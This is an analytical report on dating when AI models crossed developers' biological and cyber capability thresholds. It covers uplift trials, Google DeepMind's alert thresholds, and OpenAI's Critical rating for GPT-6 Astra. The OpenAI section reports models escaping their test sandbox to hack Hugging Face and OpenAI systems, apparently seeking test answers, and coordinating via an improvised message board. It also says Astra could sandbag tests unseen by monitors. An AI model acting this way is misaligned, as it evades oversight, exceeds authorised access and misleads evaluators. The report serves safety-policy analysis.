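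Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap. The tasks are a more likely cause. A model can supply much of the answer to a written question, but someone in a laboratory also has to handle cells without contaminating them and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The benefit could also disappear at a desk. On a long virology problem where all the novices received the key scientific paper, those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices had already got from the paper most of the help the models could give.

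Researchers testing roughly the same generation of models measured uplift ratios of 2.53 for written attack plans (in Anthropic's test of Opus 4), about 3.4 for biology problems and 1.42 for laboratory tasks. The models would have crossed a threshold set at a doubling on the first two measures, but probably not on the third. An uplift threshold can therefore have several crossing dates unless the developer specifies the task.

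An earlier pilot in a real laboratory was far too small to show whether the model helped. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task with harmless bacteria to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, a split at least that favorable to it would occur about one time in four.

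The pilot is more useful for its account of how the models' help went wrong. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. With o1, people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should record such details and give up on statistical significance in uplift studies, since people and circumstances vary too much. That is a reasonable way to learn how models help, but it would not establish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

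### A different explanation fourteen months later

Models that could outscore experts on written questions added little in the laboratory. One popular explanation was tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. The DNA assembly task seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. It looked as though the models had got nearly everyone through the planning and most people had then failed in the lab work.

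SecureBio and the research organization RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA at once, with the right ones mixed in with others. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

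| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People with a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. Choosing the pieces means reading sequences on a screen, which is the kind of work a language model should be best at. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, but their step-by-step count did not show how much damage this did. The recount shows that many errors made before the bench work had been blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered, since some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway.

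Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and that the 2025 models coped much worse with poorly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. If a lack of hands-on skill had been the main obstacle, a weak result in 2025 would have been some reassurance about the next few generations, because better advice does little to make up for it. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, that reassurance lasts only until the advice improves. In that case, the lower limit on the crossing date stays in mid-2025, and it can't be moved later on the grounds that newer models face the same barrier.

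If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, and would have raised the ratio for this task from 0.85 to about 1.75. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the same trial with better models could show nearly double the internet group's success rate instead of no visible benefit, without any improvement in the participants' manual skill.

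The recount appeared on November 6, 2026, more than fourteen months after the last session. By then Anthropic had judged that a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help beginners.

### Results about a past generation

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in an essay for METR that four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A trial like this cannot fit into the days or weeks that companies allow for tests before a release.

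The paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session and nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then the company had released Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had waited for a positive result before switching on safeguards, they would have come too late for Opus 4, but it had already switched them on as a precaution.

A slow result can still be good evidence of when a threshold was crossed. If the trial had shown a large benefit, the crossing could be dated to mid-2025 or earlier, although nobody would have known this until 2026. Because of this delay, a warning can arrive long after the crossing even when the range of possible crossing dates is narrow.

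Even a clear positive result would have been hard to attribute to a particular model. Participants could use any of the three companies' models and switch between them. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the text, Google DeepMind's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Active Site also added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in the final week. Adding them was realistic, since a determined person would use whatever was best, and withholding them would have made the trial out of date before it ended. But the upper limit would then have applied to a changing set of models from three companies, while each company's policy covers its own models.

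### Why uplift cannot be observed directly

Uplift depends on what a person who used a model would have achieved without it, which even a larger and faster trial could not observe. If someone built a weapon with a chatbot's help, investigators could read the conversations but could not rerun the past year without them. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives an estimate of the average effect on the people in the trial, but it cannot identify which of the four people who succeeded with models would have failed without them.

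The average may also be the wrong quantity to measure. A threshold that mentions "individuals or groups" with basic training concerns the few who would try to cause harm, and they may be more persistent than students paid by the hour. They could work for longer than 156 hours and recruit friends with useful skills. They might also become much better at using the models. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Uplift can rise as people learn, even if the model stays the same, so it is hard to treat the crossing as a fact about the model alone.

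Other differences, however, made the trial easier than a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one product from start to finish. Righetti concludes in the METR essay that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what models can do in the world. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, so telling people to use them more may not help.

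Researchers cannot ethically ask beginners to make a pathogen and count the successes, so the laboratory trial is also a proxy test, though a much better one than a quiz. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their requirements for a laboratory test, ahead of its resemblance to the threat. They also argue that uplift is poorly defined until researchers specify the attacker, the attacker's equipment and what counts as success. A different attacker calls for a different stand-in task, which might give a different answer.

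Linking the proxy to the harm takes judgment, which Parry and colleagues tried to measure. They asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without. A fivefold difference in success rates thus roughly doubled the perceived risk. Learning the actual result changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it.

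### Regular trials and their limits

In the METR essay, Righetti proposes running trials like this regularly, perhaps twice a year, alongside the quick tests that developers apply to every model. The trials would show how scores on the quick tests relate to actual help in the laboratory. If researchers knew that models with a certain score on a virology test gave beginners little help, and that models with a higher score gave them a lot, a developer could use a new model's score to estimate how much it would help beginners, without waiting for the next trial. The 2025 trial supplies one data point for this comparison and a baseline for what beginners can do unaided, on which experts had disagreed widely.

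Skilled staff are harder to find than money for these trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts two well-known biology test sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. AI companies could pool their contributions, or government institutes could run the trials.

Two trials a year would at best narrow the date of a crossing to a bracket of about six months, and only if each trial was large enough to give a clear answer. At 2025 success rates, each would need several hundred people, or tasks that more beginners can finish. But a task that most people complete without AI leaves little room for a benefit to appear. The quick tests could narrow the bracket further, but only while the relation between scores and laboratory success held steady. The recount gives some reason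 to doubt that it would, since people succeeded or failed partly because of details in the advice that an overall score might not reflect.

Righetti limits the proposal to decisions that a company can largely reverse. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. The company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen. The proposal also fails if the possible harm in the months between trials is too great to accept. Righetti therefore wants companies to test safeguards and have them ready before any trial shows that they need them.

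The 2025 trial also covers only beginners carrying out established procedures. Testing whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. The next biological threshold in Anthropic's policy, which concerns novel weapons, would need such evidence.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a 2026 repeat would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters had not seen the recount, which makes a larger improvement more plausible. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

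Developers have begun to test how much laboratory work a model can do without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a new test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carries out parts of a laboratory project in simulation, using harmless organisms. This kind of test doesn't require recruiting participants or running an eight-week trial, so developers can repeat it for each release. But it has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much a model helps a novice, which is what OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns.

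## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: a dated warning and later rule-outs

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in general terms that a coming model might cross a biological threshold. Google DeepMind formalizes such warnings by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025, and Google DeepMind judged several later models to be still below the critical level. If those judgments are right, the warning came almost nine months or more before the crossing. There is no such minimum for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological warnings, because neither company later judged a stronger model to be below the threshold.

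### How Google DeepMind chooses the gap

Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, so it tries to set the alert threshold low enough that no model could go from there to the critical level between two tests. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the aim is that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

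Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 and that models gain at most 15 points between tests. The alert then has to be at 65 or lower. If progress doubles to 30 points per interval, Google DeepMind must either lower the alert to 50 or test twice as often. The scheme also assumes that ability grows without large sudden jumps. The jump in OpenAI models' hacking scores in late 2025 suggests that the gap between the alert and the critical level may have to be very wide to be safe. Google DeepMind responds to an exceptional jump by running extra tests, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel.

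Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, tied the gap to computing power. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, summarizes the rule as a buffer of at least sixfold in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 model card mentions only regular testing and extra tests after jumps.

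Google DeepMind has also changed how it describes the gap between its alert thresholds and the critical levels. In May 2025 it said it set alerts "significantly below" those levels, but the glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) places them "marginally earlier". The company may move an alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer, or if a model has reached the threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The new wording doesn't prove that Google DeepMind moved any particular threshold, but it means outsiders can't tell from a reached alert how far a model is from the critical level.

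An alert threshold is most informative while models stay below it. Once a model reaches it, the threshold no longer guarantees a margin below the critical level. A later model might cross that level within weeks or not for years, and only further tests can narrow down the timing.

### The verdicts from March 2025 to February 2026

The entries below come from the Gemini 2.5 Pro card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The first two dates come from the models' version names, and the others are publication dates. A blank cell means Google DeepMind gave no separate finding or score.

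The "key skills" test is a set of about 50 hacking challenges, each covering one skill, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The "offense suite" is a separate set that the company retired in November 2025. The "end-to-end" challenges, new that month, simulate whole attacks with several stages.

**Cyber uplift level 1**

| Date | Model | Alert reached? | Critical level reached? | Challenges solved |
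|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Yes | No | Key skills: 6/8 easy, 11/28 medium, 4/12 hard. Offense suite: 75/76 easy, 10/13 medium, 1/13 hard |
| May 6, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | No | Key skills: 5/8 easy, 13/28 medium, 4/12 hard |
| August 1, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes | No | Key skills: 6/8 easy, 17/28 medium, 4/12 hard. Offense suite: 73/76 easy, 13/13 medium, 3/13 hard |
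| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No | Key skills: 11/12 hard. End-to-end: 0/13 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | No | |

The biological and chemical verdicts belong to a level that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. These verdicts are based mainly on experts' judgment, so the last column describes the evidence.

**CBRN uplift level 1**

| Date | Model | Alert reached? | Critical level reached? | Evidence |
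|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | No | No | Multiple-choice tests; experts' assessment of longer answers |
| May 6, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | Judged unlikely | No new tests |
| August 1, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes | Undetermined; judged "no" by November | Higher multiple-choice scores than earlier models; experts' attempts to get dangerous help |
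| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No | No | Better scores on laboratory questions, no significant change on virology; experts' attempts; an outside laboratory trial |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | No | Accurate answers, but incomplete at critical stages |

### Almost nine months of warning in cyber

The cyber table contains an alert followed by four rule-outs, enough to set a lower limit on the lead time. A cautious date for the warning is May 9, 2025, when Google DeepMind updated the model card that discloses the alert. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the company had still not published a card, although the model was already out.

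The last rule-out is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. The card gives no day, so the cautious choice is February 1, which is 268 days, or 8.8 months, after the public warning on May 9, 2025. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the critical level and the company had no stronger model at the time, the crossing came later and the lead time was longer than 8.8 months. The company may have had the warning before the public did, because a spokesperson told Fortune that it had tested the model that prompted the warning before releasing it. Counting from March 25 gives 10.3 months.

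If the last rule-out was a mistake, an earlier one may still hold. The next table shows the lower limit that remains in each case. Where Google DeepMind gives only a month, the table uses the first day of that month.

| Latest rule-out that is correct | Months from the March 25 version | Months from the May 9 card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
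| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, May 2025 | 1.4 | None |

If all of them were wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro already met the critical level in March 2025, there was no lead time.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro rule-out adds the most months but has the least published evidence. Google DeepMind reports that the model's cyber ability had increased but still did not provide the uplift required for the critical level, and the model card gives no scores. The published results for Gemini 3 Pro show that it solved none of the 13 end-to-end challenges. A skeptic who accepts only rule-outs with published results would stop at November 2025 and count 5.8 months.

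Even the score of zero challenges solved out of 13 is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts one success as a solution. Ten failures leave as much doubt about the true success rate as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 200 would put it below about 1.5%. The company also called these results preliminary.

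The limit may also be slightly too long, because Google DeepMind finished the tested version before it published the card and may already have had a stronger internal checkpoint by then. In February 2026 it described Gemini 3.1 Pro as its most advanced model for complex tasks, but that description may not have included models still in training.

As of February 2026 the cyber crossing was right-censored, so the lead time had no known upper limit and could have been nine months or several years. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced a new top model for coding, office work and cyber defense on September 30, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses it afresh against both critical levels. A correct cyber rule-out of Argon would raise the lower limit to more than 16 months, while a finding that Argon had reached the level would supply an upper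 limit. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that the model went first to vetted cyber defenders, but that doesn't settle which of these applies, because a company might restrict a powerful hacking tool on either side of the threshold.

### Did the cyber alert move?

The calculation assumes that the 2025 alert and the 2026 rule-out refer to the same critical level. Google DeepMind revised its framework between the two, in September 2025. It says its new method more directly assesses the additional harm expected in the real world, whereas the old one concentrated on capability. A warning under the old method may therefore concern a slightly different event from the one the later rule-outs exclude.

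The alert threshold may have changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it by solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges. In November 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's result of 11 out of 12 "takes" it above the alert threshold, as if earlier models had been below it. Elsewhere the same report says that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet an alert threshold, so perhaps the wording is just loose. But if the company had raised the threshold in between, the warning for the new threshold dates from November, and the February rule-out shows only that the lead time was at least about two months.

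Comparing scores doesn't resolve this. The November report lists the Gemini 2.5 models as solving 6 of the 12 hard challenges, while the earlier cards list 4. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro or more attempts might explain the difference. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's eleven solves also relied on an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges without it.

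The company had good reasons for changing the tests. A model that solves 11 of 12 challenges has nearly exhausted them, and Google DeepMind had foreseen this and commissioned harder ones from the same outside firm. The new challenges also resemble real attacks more closely. But Gemini 3 Pro got a nearly perfect score on the old test, and the company then used a new one to rule out that it had crossed the capability threshold. Cybersecurity experts judge whether a model has crossed by reviewing its results on the new test, rather than by applying a fixed score.

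Outside critics object mainly to this discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and the researchers criticize thresholds that use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues add that companies often use private tests, so outsiders can hardly verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, and a company with a vague policy may still judge its models carefully, but the 8.8 months depend on those judgments.

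Google DeepMind replies that it builds a safety margin into each verdict. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. It also hires outside testers, who found that a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro did some well-defined hacking tasks faster than people but had more trouble with hard ones. The company's security team considered this consistent with its internal results.

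### The biological alert that lapsed

In August 2025 Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty about Deep Think that Anthropic had faced about Claude Opus 4. The model's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, but the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind released it with extra safeguards and, unlike Anthropic, later returned to the question. In November it announced that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level.

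Gemini 3 Pro later fell short of the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. It did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions and about as well on virology, so a drop in ability can't easily explain this. Google DeepMind attributes the result to its revised framework, which it calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The 2025 critical level concerned significant help that substantially increased the ability of actors with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new level concerns uplift for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale.

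Counting from the August alert to the rule-out of Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a lower limit of six months on the lead time. Under the revised standard, however, no model had reached the alert by February 2026, so there was no warning to count from. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem across the industry, where outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening when a company revises its commitments without a clear justification.

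Google DeepMind did explain its biological verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Experts found that the model's answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web and had too few details for someone with modest resources to act on. Most of the benefit was in saving time. Outside testers thought the model might save time for technically trained people but would help others little and sometimes hinder them. The company kept its safeguards in place anyway.

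It also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which from its description appears to be the 2025 trial of beginners discussed in the previous section. That trial tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. Now that its failures have been recounted, it supports the rule-out less than it seemed to in November 2025.

Google DeepMind repeated its general position in July 2026, when Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said the company had not yet reached a critical level, citing tests it runs throughout development (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). If she was right, the biological crossing came after mid-July 2026. But an interview remark without a named model or a score is weaker evidence than a model card.

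### Solving a challenge and helping an attacker

Both critical levels concern uplift, while most of the tests measure what a model can do alone. In cyber, Google DeepMind links the two by reasoning that attacks become cheaper, and expected harm rises, when a model automates the skills they require. With experts, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, split each into seven phases from reconnaissance to the final objective, and estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could take over. It then chose challenges that cover the skills involved.

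One advantage of the method is that it explains why Google DeepMind counted computing costs when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. An attacker gains little from a model that costs more to run than the labor it replaces. In this mode, the model did considerably worse once those costs were included.

But challenge results are least reliable as a measure of uplift when a model fails, which is the case the rule-out relies on. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model completes four of them every time. It would score zero on the end-to-end test, yet an attacker who could do the fifth stage by hand would avoid most of the work. Failure on all 13 challenges is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence that it could not help a person carry them out. Google DeepMind would need results for individual stages, or a trial with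 people, to determine whether it could help.

Trials with people were rare at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind does run such experiments on manipulation. To test whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, it recruited 610 participants, had some of them talk to a chatbot, and gave the others flashcards with arguments on the same topics. Its cyber evaluation of the same model had no such comparison group.

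## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating: a crossing somewhere between two models

By February 2026, Google DeepMind had issued a warning about its models' cyber capabilities and had several times ruled out that they had crossed its threshold, which gave the crossing a lower limit but no upper one. OpenAI's record for its Critical cyber level gives both limits. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical, and on September 1, 2026 it announced that the more capable GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. The crossing should therefore lie between these two models. A research model that OpenAI never released complicates this, because it drove a break-in at another company in July, weeks before OpenAI reported any concern about Astra.

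### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach a High cybersecurity rating by automating entire cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), repeats both. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

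If T₁ is the date on which a model first meets the first condition and T₂ the date for the second, the crossing date is

T = min(T₁, T₂)

so good evidence about one condition gives only an upper limit. A model may have met the other condition earlier. OpenAI did not specify which one Astra met. Its plain-language summary, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, resembles the first condition, but it leaves out "all severity levels" and "critical" and adds "with the right tools and access".

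Both levels describe what a model can do, so OpenAI could give Astra a target and see whether it succeeded. But the difference between High and Critical depends heavily on the words "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI attaches no number to either.

### Twenty-five days from doubt to verdict

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High in cyber |
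| July 8 to 19 | Models under test get out of their isolated environment and attack Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| September 1 | OpenAI announces that Astra meets Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 22 | OpenAI releases two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treats both as High |
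| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber follows |
| December 1 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its results |

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. Anthropic took more than 15 months to do the same for its biological threshold, and its positive finding was for a much newer model. This is partly because a computer can run a hacking test overnight, while a laboratory trial with beginners takes months.

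OpenAI paused work twice before the release, but neither pause shows when the crossing happened. After the July incident, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks and was meant to secure the systems OpenAI uses to train and test models. On August 7, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these jobs were still on hold on August 18, along with the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on August 28.

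September 1 is the date OpenAI decided to rate Astra Critical, and the safeguards may have influenced the timing of that decision. OpenAI announced the rating in the same document in which it said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It attributes the firmer rating to more evidence and additional evaluations since August, and does not say that the model had improved in that time.

The crossing date matters more for Critical than for High, because Critical requires safeguards during development. OpenAI did not require monitoring for every use of Astra with tools until after August 7. If Astra already met the threshold in mid-July, OpenAI worked with it for about three weeks without that protection. The August notice came too late to be an early warning, unless the model crossed the threshold during training later that month.

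### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests and includes results from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Breaking 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
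| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attacks with several stages, average success | 27% | 59% |

These results show a large difference between the models. On Sandbox Bench, for instance, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in Astra's favor about one time in 500. But a large improvement over Sol doesn't show that Astra reached Critical, because Critical is an absolute threshold.

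Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated, because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

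The most direct evidence comes from laboratory tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

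OpenAI reports no matching attempt by Sol, so the case that Sol was below Critical rests on its lower scores in the other tests, which are proxies. Sol might have failed the browser test too, and its single success on Sandbox Bench suggests it would have struggled, but a reader can't check this.

Irregular's results are more mixed than OpenAI's. Astra found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones, and that neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Someone who reads "hardened" as strictly as Irregular does could argue that Astra had not crossed the threshold, which would leave the crossing date without an upper limit.

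OpenAI can reasonably point to its browser result, since most people would consider the official release of a major browser hardened. The two sets of tests may also have differed in effort. OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day and direct up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. A browser and an operating system are still few for a threshold worded as "many", though OpenAI can also count the flaws Astra found in other software.

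### How narrow is the bracket?

The public ratings alone place the crossing after OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol and no later than September 1. Sol came after GPT-5.5, which outside testers examined in April, and OpenAI was already running it in evaluations by July 13. That window is therefore at least seven weeks and at most five months long.

The August tests probably shorten the interval in which the crossing could have happened. OpenAI reached its first conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement, so a version of Astra existed by August 6. If that version was as capable as the one OpenAI judged in September, the latest possible crossing date is almost four weeks earlier. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training in August, so the two versions may not have been identical.

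The first training pause suggests that the crossing may have come even earlier. OpenAI does not give exact dates for the two-week pause, but if it began on July 20, when the company traced the incident to its own models, it would have ended on August 3, only days before the conclusion about Astra. Much of the ability found in those tests may therefore have been present by late July. This is a guess, because the pause covered only part of Astra's training.

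The lower limit is also less secure because OpenAI may already have had a stronger model when it made Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that training runs for several research models began in May and June. In July the company described one of them as "even more capable" than Sol. If that model overtook Sol before OpenAI had finished Sol, the latest safe lower limit is an older model, such as GPT-5.5 in April.

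GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both came after Astra, so rating them below Critical doesn't show when OpenAI first had a model above that threshold. Such ratings may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform in a test, could do so without its monitors noticing.

### Which models took part in the July incident?

The models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident distinguishes between the models involved.

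| Model | Part in the incident |
|---|---|
| Internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Drove the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data |
| Another internal model, from the same family as Astra | Gained control of some OpenAI systems in a separate run on July 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None |

The crossing date is when the first model met the threshold, whether or not OpenAI planned to release that model, so Astra's absence doesn't settle the date. The research model is the obvious candidate. If it met the threshold, the latest possible crossing date moves back to July 13 or earlier, since the intrusion into Hugging Face ended that day.

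OpenAI's own descriptions come close to the second Critical condition. The technical report concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Without human direction, the agents found unknown flaws and combined them into a new route of attack. Their assigned goal was only to solve a test. In its first statement on the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that abilities seen in outside evaluations "do apply in real-world settings".

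There are also reasons to doubt that the research model met the threshold. The agents used weaknesses that a well-run target might not have, such as passwords and keys that users had left exposed online. They also shared discoveries across separate test runs through an improvised message board, which OpenAI thinks let them do much more than one agent could have done alone. The word "hardened" appears in a chapter of lessons for security teams, where OpenAI was not applying the definitions in its framework. OpenAI had also already investigated the incident when it called Astra its first Critical model.

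The objection about cooperation is weaker than it looks, because Astra's browser test allowed 64 subagents. If cooperating copies can count toward Astra's rating, it is hard to see why cooperation should disqualify the research model. The difference is that OpenAI had authorized Astra's subagents to work together, which concerns obedience, not ability. The exposed passwords and the small number of targets are better objections, though the second condition doesn't require "many" targets.

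Sol's involvement is weaker evidence against its High rating. One Sol agent gained limited access, but the system blocked its attempts to go further. Its strategy was also not novel, because it repeated an attack that the research model had developed.

The third model, from Astra's family, is also weak evidence of an earlier crossing. It gained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI emphasizes that the model's post-training differed from Astra's, and post-training can greatly change a model's abilities. The model's existence does show that the Astra family was developed enough by mid-July to be used in hacking tests.

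| What a reader accepts | Latest possible crossing date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict on Astra | September 1 |
| Also, that the version tested in early August was equally capable | August 6 |
| That the research model met the second condition | July 13 |

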